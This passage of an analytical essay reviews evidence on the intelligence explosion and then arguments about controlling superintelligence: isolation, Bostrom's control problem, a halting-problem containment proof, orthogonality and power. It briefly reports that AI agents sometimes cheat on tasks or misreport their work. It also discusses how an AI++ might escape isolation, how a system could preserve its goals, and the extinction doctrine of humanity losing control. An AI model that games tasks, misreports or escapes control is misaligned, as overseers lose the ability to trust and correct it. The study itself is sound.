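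This is a good warning against extending a curve just because it has fitted so far, but it is less helpful for predicting what would stop an intelligence explosion. Population growth slowed largely because people had fewer children, which is closer to one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters than to diminishing returns.

Thorstad's second reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, and here he has data from three fields:

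- **Drugs.** In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. In the 2000s they approved less than one.
- **Farming.** Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.
- **Computer chips.** This is the eighteenfold rise, between 1971 and 2014, in the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going.

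The chip figure is the closest to AI, and it is compatible with very high returns. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of output, so r for chips was around 5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data include spending on equipment as well as people, so r for research labour alone would be lower. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

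The drug figures can't be converted the same way, because a newly approved drug doesn't represent a percentage improvement. But they do show that some fields have become far less productive than others, so it is risky to judge AI software by the average field.

Thorstad also considers whether AI researchers might avoid this slowdown. Research slows down partly because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and he grants that machines would cope better with this. But he thinks the main cause is that the easy discoveries have already been made, and replacing the researchers doesn't change that. This seems right, though research could still speed up if the number of researchers grew fast enough.

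### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single slow step can hold up a whole process. Thorstad takes the following rule from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the last tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. In general, if the improved parts used to take a share p of the time, and they now run s times faster, the total speed-up is:

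1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the improved parts originally take 90% of the time (p = 0.9), making them ten times faster makes the whole process only 5.3 times faster, and making them infinitely fast makes it ten times faster. The limit depends on their share of the time, not on the number of steps. If nine of ten steps together take only half the time, speeding them up can at most double the speed of the whole process.

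The rule assumes that every step remains necessary in the same amount. Research is more flexible than that, since a team with unlimited programming help and very little human judgement will do things differently from a team with the reverse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a formula that allows for this. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most:

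1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With α = 0.9, the limit is tenfold if σ is 0, meaning no substitution is possible, which is Thorstad's result. It is a hundredfold if σ is 0.5 and about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Tadepalli's value comes from a model of how AI automates the wider economy, not from observations of AI laboratories, so the real limit could be much lower or higher. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, reaching a hundredfold at 99% even with no substitution.

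Thorstad's fourth reason is the physical limits on hardware. The smallest transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware will keep improving at its old pace, but they don't count directly against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses a fixed stock of hardware.

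Software must have limits too, and Thorstad suggests that methods such as neural networks may already be close to their best possible performance, since people have worked on them for so long. Recent progress makes it hard to believe that the methods of a few years ago were close to that limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, though this doesn't show how much improvement is left.

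Kirk-Giannini and Davidson wrote *Rebooting the Singularity* in reply to recent philosophical critics of the hypothesis. They defend both the weak version, which they find easier to support, and the strong version. For the strong version, they offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur.

Thorstad allows that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold limit on the speed of research would also allow some years of very rapid progress. But a short burst of progress wouldn't establish Chalmers's conclusion, because AI++ is a long way above AI+. That conclusion requires the stronger hypothesis that Thorstad attacks, which depends largely on the size of r.

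### Estimates of the returns to software research

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, the usual method of estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year and efficiency doubles every nine months. Efficiency then doubles four times for every three doublings of input, so r is about 1.33.

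Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in 2025, comparing how fast efficiency doubled in particular areas of software with how fast research input grew. Davidson also produced an estimate with Thomas Houlden, based on computer vision, the field in which programs learn to recognise images. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill covered three subfields of AI and measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each. Tadepalli collects these figures:

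| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Particular areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

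Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on overlapping data and similar models, and a handful of people did much of the research.

If the central values are right, progress could speed up sharply. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1, which Jones's model rules out, means that researchers help each other more than they duplicate work. With these values, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the recent pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year's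 progress at the current pace would take about five weeks.

This timetable depends on more than r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be about 1.39, but each doubling would speed up progress by only 14%. A tenfold acceleration would then take about 17 doublings and 32 months. Both timetables assume that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that nothing else slows progress.

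A more basic problem is how to measure efficiency. Tadepalli draws on four measures and sets the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold a year, based on headcounts at the leading laboratories. Dividing each measure's growth rate by the growth rate of staff gives very different values of r:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to *run* a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
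| Computing power needed to *train* a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The first measure is the most relevant, because lower running costs let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. It is also the least certain. It comes from the prices of a few models over less than two years, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

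The last row shows how far off the other rows could be. Some algorithms, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help mainly when developers train very large models. According to an analysis that Tadepalli cites, these scale-dependent changes account for 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. Developers could use these algorithms because they kept getting more chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the same research might bring much smaller gains. Chan and colleagues accept that existing estimates of r may be too high for this reason.

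They also give reasons why the estimates of r might be too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and ignore later training and better software for using tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, improvements in quality matter more than the estimates reflect.

No one can calculate how far these errors cancel out. Based on the published numbers, r > 1 is a reasonable guess, but a fairly modest correction in either direction could settle whether it is true.

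### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Experiments need chips, so a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. But better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones, and so need fewer chips for each discovery.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute as a question about σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. In terms of r, λ and β, an explosion then requires:

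- **If σ is above 1,** r must be above 1. Labour can replace computing power well enough for the usual condition to apply.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** r multiplied by labour's share of research costs must be above 1. If salaries made up a third of the costs, r would have to be above 3.
- **If σ is below 1,** β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

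The last case is so restrictive because adding labour without adding computing power can raise research effort only up to a limit. Suppose research effort is 2 × K × L ÷ (K + L), where K is computing power and L is labour, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. If both start at 1, effort is 1. With K still at 1, ten times as much labour raises effort to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

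Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period, while wages rose. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, it was presumably a good substitute for labour. This approach gives a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. At that value, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power goes with about 2.6% more computing power per employee.

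The second model counts experiments rather than computing power. As the leading models get larger, an experiment at nearly full scale needs more chips, and its cost has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make experiments and full-scale training runs cheaper by the same proportion, and the companies would use the savings to train larger models.

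The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on it in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second model, because it sets the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and the model is meant to show how companies vary that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which puts experiments at 90% of research computing power and final training runs at only 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but their ratios of research to training differ by a factor of 27.

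The main question is whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though such experiments may reveal little about much larger ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the required experiments still grow with the leading models. Removing it would require researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating. AI might supply them, but nobody has shown that it can.

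### Models from 2026

Several papers from 2026 examine whether the loop is strong enough for an explosion today, before AI can do all of the research. They give somewhat different conditions for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

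1. The return to research, which is the same ratio of growth rates as r.
2. The percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%.
3. The percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. With the available data, the condition is that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point compound to a factor of 2.4, and gains of 15% to a factor of 4.0.

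On this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough, though Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the 9% depends on people's judgments of their own productivity, which may be inaccurate. This kind of estimate is still useful because it concerns AI's actual contribution and doesn't assume that AI has replaced everyone.

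Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model has two parts, each using one unit of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. If AI makes that part a hundred times more efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to the second part can save at most another 0.01 units. They call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. It results from the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, but within the software. This seems likely because AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient.

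Other sectors might help sustain an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

For example, suppose that 1% more software technology speeds up progress in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, and that 1% more hardware technology speeds up progress in hardware by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Neither sector would accelerate alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both advance by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for acceleration. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors,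 and find a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on this condition, and a simulation can't establish whether it will hold. Hardware progress also has to wait for factories, so this process wouldn't produce an explosion within weeks.

Tadepalli returns to software progress alone and separates it into two kinds. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI supplies an enormous amount of labour for some tasks, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them and there are no additional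 researchers.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines the four measures above into one growth rate and gets an r of 1.07. At that value, doubling cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 required for the next doubling.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the capability estimate takes a more roundabout route:

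1. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth, and more computing power for the rest.
3. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
4. With σ at 0.61, the capability version of r comes to 3.45.

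Capability therefore looks like much less of an obstacle than efficiency. But step 3 assumes that only length makes tasks hard, so AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Deciding which of two experiments to run might take a good researcher five minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks also come from software and research problems with clear measures of success, so they may leave out the kind of work that AI finds hardest.

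To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only the capability condition held in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. The result is more useful as a guide to what we most need to find out. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

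The model omits two factors that could matter more than anything it includes. The first is computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, and omitting it may make an explosion look easier than it is. The second is AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which the model can represent only as a gain in efficiency on that task. This may make an explosion look harder than it is.

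### What AI companies report

The companies' internal figures are the closest thing to direct observation of the loop. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect several of them. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

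If writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time and now took none, they would get through about 1.4 times as much work, so the code figure doesn't mean that research has become five times faster. The 26% figure is more informative. Anthropic's staff sorted their research and development work into 378 categories and weighted them by the time spent on each. If AI took over 26% of that time and needed no supervision, the same people could do about 35% more. That estimate would be too low if AI also ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and too high if the staff spent much of the time they saved checking the results.

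The best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated system produced ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But when OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 could find faults in research code, it failed some tests that experienced researchers could pass. AI agents also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done. This is a particular problem in research because a false result can waste weeks of further work.

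If AI reached the level of expert researchers, there could be millions of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and it leaves no chips for experiments or customers.

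Time may be harder to save than labour. A large training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. Developers can improve a finished model several times with shorter additional training, but perhaps not indefinitely. Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can produce their own practice material and check the answers in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for the results of real experiments.

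The company figures cover less than two years, during which the companies were also hiring people and buying chips. They show that AI is taking over research work quickly, but the work it took over first was probably the easiest to automate. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is compatible with reaching 100% soon or with leveling off at 90%.

### How far ahead the data reach

Thorstad's objection that Chalmers's Turing example comes from a single moment applies much less to the data on software and chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved about every 8.4 months, or almost 16 times. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe needs only nine halvings. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times. Rapid progress can therefore continue through very large improvements, even when each halving or doubling takes more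 research than the last.

But r can change along the way. Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into limits of computation and physics, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Even a gradual fall could make a large difference. If the parameters started at their averages but β rose by 0.1 with every doubling of efficiency, the first doubling would still make progress 31% faster, but the pace would peak after four doublings at a little under twice its original level and then fall. Measuring r at the start would give the same result whether β later rose or stayed constant.

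An r below 1 today doesn't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 9%, but it could pass 15% as AI takes on more kinds of research. The loop could then sustain itself for a while, even if it later weakened.

The long records have another limitation, which matters more for Chalmers's argument. People did almost all of the research behind them, and their intelligence stayed about the same while their numbers, budgets and computing power grew. The data therefore provide some evidence about the effect of adding researchers to a field, but very little about the effect of having researchers who are more intelligent, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

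## Definitions in arguments about controlling superintelligence

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it told us how to keep it under control. Later writers disagree about whether that condition can be met, and many of them argue from a definition of superintelligence. Some of their conclusions follow from the definition, but others depend on what the machine has access to, how fast it can act and what its goals are.

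### Chalmers on values and isolation

Chalmers sorts safety measures into internal constraints, which concern how people build a system, and external constraints, which concern its relations with us.

One internal constraint is to leave out certain capacities, for example by building a machine that answers questions but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks this could be a useful first step, but he expects it to be unstable because someone will eventually build systems with abilities like ours. He therefore focuses on values, a word he uses broadly for goals, desires and preferences. A system that values scientific progress will tend to build successors that value it too, so the values of the first systems could shape the whole series.

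How well people can choose a system's values depends on how they build it. A brain emulation would start with roughly the values of the person it came from, including their faults. A programmer who wrote a system by hand could write in its goals. With a system that learns, which is the kind developers build today, people control only the starting point, the learning procedure and the rewards.

Good values might also be lost on the way to AI++. Chalmers suggests that in a crisis, saving the world might require creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. He also thinks we can't expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system values science but is neutral about human existence. Hanson considers it more important that AI systems obey the law than that they share our values. Chalmers answers that a system far more powerful than us would have little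 incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

Another internal constraint would slow the explosion. If the first AI+ systems are strongly averse to creating further systems, people can study each generation before allowing the next. With six months of study per generation and gains of 10%, a hundredfold increase would take about 25 years. Chalmers calls this idea "very far from foolproof".

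His main external constraint is isolation, which means keeping non-human systems apart from our world until people have checked that they are benign. He thinks isolation would probably give people at least an initial period to observe early human-level AI and AI+ without handing the systems any control. With AI++, he thinks it would almost certainly fail if the system wanted to get out. Perfect isolation would be pointless at any level, because a machine that had no effect on us would be useless.

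This verdict does not follow from the definitions alone. AI++ is as far above us as we are above mice in overall intelligence, but a correlation obstacle could leave such a system weak at the particular skills it would need to escape. The verdict also assumes that the system would try to leave and has some means of doing so. Whether a locked cell holds a genius depends, as with any other prisoner, on how well the cell was built and who has the key. Conversely, a system that falls short of AI+ overall might still be hard to isolate if its few outstanding skills were the relevant ones.

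### Bostrom's control problem

Bostrom gave the control problem its usual form in his 2014 book, and *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his account. He treats it as a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act in its interests, as shareholders rely on managers. Here, humanity is the principal and a newly created superintelligence is the agent. Bostrom groups the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to make it want what is good for people.

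Shareholders have auditors, contracts and courts, and these work partly because shareholders can hire someone who understands the business as well as the managers do. Bostrom's definition rules out hiring such a person to oversee a superintelligence. If a superintelligence far outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, it presumably outperforms them at auditing, law and negotiation too. This is Good's reasoning about designing machines, applied to supervising them. It wouldn't apply to a machine that was superhuman only at chess.

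But the definition compares the machine with human minds, while the principal in Bostrom's problem is humanity, with its institutions, computers and other AI systems. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), experts use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest minds in every domain, and even for AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. Whether an unaided panel of human auditors could keep up with the first kind depends on the panel, but no such panel could keep up with the second.

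A principal can sometimes check the results of a task even when the system is better at it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, however hard the proof was to find, but nobody can check an economic policy or a corporate strategy that way. A principal is worst off where results are hard to check, and we can't tell from the definition of superintelligence how many important tasks are like that.

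### A proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that "total containment" of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but their proof uses a different one:

- A superintelligent machine has a program, R, which takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to the result. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program.
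- The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or will run forever. Turing proved that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input. The argument then goes:

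1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always tells us correctly whether running a program on an input will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, with no effect on the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops. So it harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore tell us whether T halts on I.
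5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So there is no such procedure as Harm.

Containment as they define it requires Harm, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They add that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it displays superintelligence. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

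### What the proof covers

Steps 1 to 5 are valid, but they don't depend on the machine being intelligent. The definition of a superintelligent machine requires only that it can run any program and act on the world. An ordinary laptop connected to a printer meets this definition, apart from its limited memory. The program in step 2 is trivial to write and isn't intelligent.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has yet proved or refuted the conjecture.

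The theorem in Alfonseca's paper already applies to the programs that people run every day, although he said in an interview with Yuan (2021) that if people never reach artificial general intelligence, "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise". The paper itself makes this point with the example of a smartphone app. Nobody can prove that launching one won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, but people use their phones anyway.

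Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider an inspector that uses a statistical model to guess which inputs might make a program misbehave, and then tests each guess. Even if the model has learned from every known flaw, an inspector that declares a program safe after some computable number of guesses will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. A better model finds more flaws within a given number of guesses, but the theorem applies however intelligent the inspector is, not only when people inspect machines more intelligent than themselves.

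The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within weeks. It points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

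Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such a system could still solve the problems people care about. This seems right. The assumption is also too weak for the proof, which requires a program whose harmful acts depend on how a simulation turns out. A program could simulate anything it was given and still never do anything harmful, whatever happened in the simulation.

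In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, which they define as its outputs always satisfying some formal test of what people want. But developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting with components they have proved aligned and combining them in ways that preserve the property. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle check every input, but this is infeasible in practice because even 300-bit inputs have about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to write the formal test, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

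The argument also depends on its definition of "containable", which requires a strategy that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. An inspector that refuses every program it can't prove safe will never approve a harmful one, so its only mistakes will be refusing harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice people must accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but still positive. The theorem doesn't imply this for the dangerous error of approving a harmful program, but an inspector cautious enough to avoid that error might refuse every useful system.

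Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program will eventually catch any violation of a fixed prohibition, but no method can clear every program that complies. A gatekeeper can meet a weaker requirement by using a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about programs written to deceive the inspector. Whether a superintelligence would write such programs depends on its goals.

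The claim that we might not notice superintelligence has the same weakness as the claim about containment, because a question that no procedure can answer for every program may still be answerable for particular programs. No procedure can tell for every possible program whether it plays chess well, but chess programs have ratings. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the "busy beaver", the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 2021, there were still about 40 machines with five internal states that no one had been able to prove run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is still undecidable.

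Wording has added to the confusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) omitted the word "total" when they called containment impossible. The Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, also omits it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and the word "fully" is as important there as "total" is here.

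Safety is hard to verify because nobody has a formal definition of harm to humans, and in an intelligence explosion the system also keeps changing. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fixed but highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably at once. Someone who gives up completeness can still hope for a method that is infallible and tractable. Gumbau Mezquita also extends the limits on verification to systems that modify themselves. For Chalmers, the ideal is an AI whose values, and those of all its successors, people can prove to be benign, but he thinks it optimistic to expect this of the first AI++.

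### Whether a superintelligence could have any goal

The standard argument that superintelligence threatens humanity combines the intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, sets out a version of it:

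1. There is a non-negligible chance that someone will develop AI far better than the most intelligent humans at achieving its ends.
2. Being better at achieving ends doesn't bring the ability to avoid ends that would be disastrous for humanity.
3. So such a system may have disastrous ends.
4. Because it would be so much more intelligent than us, we could hardly stop it.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that arguments of this kind use "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that outgrows human control needs general intelligence, which they take to include the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching the goals a system already has. The argument is invalid if the meaning changes between premises, and they say at least one premise is false if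 it stays the same. They still think that instrumentally intelligent systems could do great damage if people design or use them badly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the standard argument survives this distinction. One way to defend it is to use the instrumental sense throughout, as Sauchelli does. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Müller himself had described intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals. The dispute is then whether instrumental intelligence is enough for an intelligence explosion.

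An intelligence explosion seems to need only systems with a wide range of skills, such as writing code and planning experiments, and "general" can mean just that. It doesn't need systems that evaluate whether building a successor is worthwhile. A machine that did might decide against it, which would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. Müller and Cannon's objection applies to anyone who treats a wide range of skills as if it included wisdom about goals, but the explosion argument doesn't have to make that assumption.

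A machine that reflected on its goals might keep them. It would need a standard to judge them by, and if its only standard was its present goals, it would usually find that keeping them was the best way to achieve them. Sauchelli notes that Bostrom expects some superintelligences to preserve their goals for this kind of reason. People can likewise fully understand a moral argument and remain unmoved by it.

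Chalmers traces the underlying disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a fully rational system could have any values at all. Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion". People would find it harder to set the values of later systems, which might reject the chosen values as irrational, but the systems might have better values than ours. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He adds that even if intelligence constrains values, it needn't make them moral.

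Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires wisdom, but his others don't. Under the 1998 definition, a machine that pursued a worthless goal with enormous skill might not count as superintelligent, though it would be just as dangerous.

The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. We can't use it to predict which goals a particular training method will produce, so showing that dangerous goals are likely takes evidence about how developers build AI. Even the claim about possibility needs the words "more or less", since a system whose goal was to be as unintelligent as possible wouldn't stay superintelligent for long.

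### Whether intelligence brings power

The last step of Sauchelli's argument moves from greater intelligence to the claim that we could hardly stop the system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit the power of an AI system even as its capabilities grow. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that would matter in a struggle for control.

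The forecasting results so far are compatible with this prediction. But the best bots caught up with professional forecasters in about a year, and matching them does not suggest that the bots have reached a limit.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about AI into three doctrines, which help show what Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first develops superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or permanently lose its power. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. *AI as Normal Technology* is closest to this third doctrine.

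Supporters of the first two doctrines can reply that intelligence is a way of getting power, since humans dominate other animals with technology they invented by thinking. But inventing it took thousands of years, many people, and a great deal of physical trial and error. How much power a superintelligence could gain therefore depends on how much of that process it could skip or speed up.

### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

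Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to put numbers on this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He separates three things:

- Intelligence (I) is how well an agent chooses hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge and computing budget.
- Knowledge (K) is what the agent can find out without doing experiments or gaining new permissions.
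- Control (C) is the set of actions that it is able and allowed to carry out.

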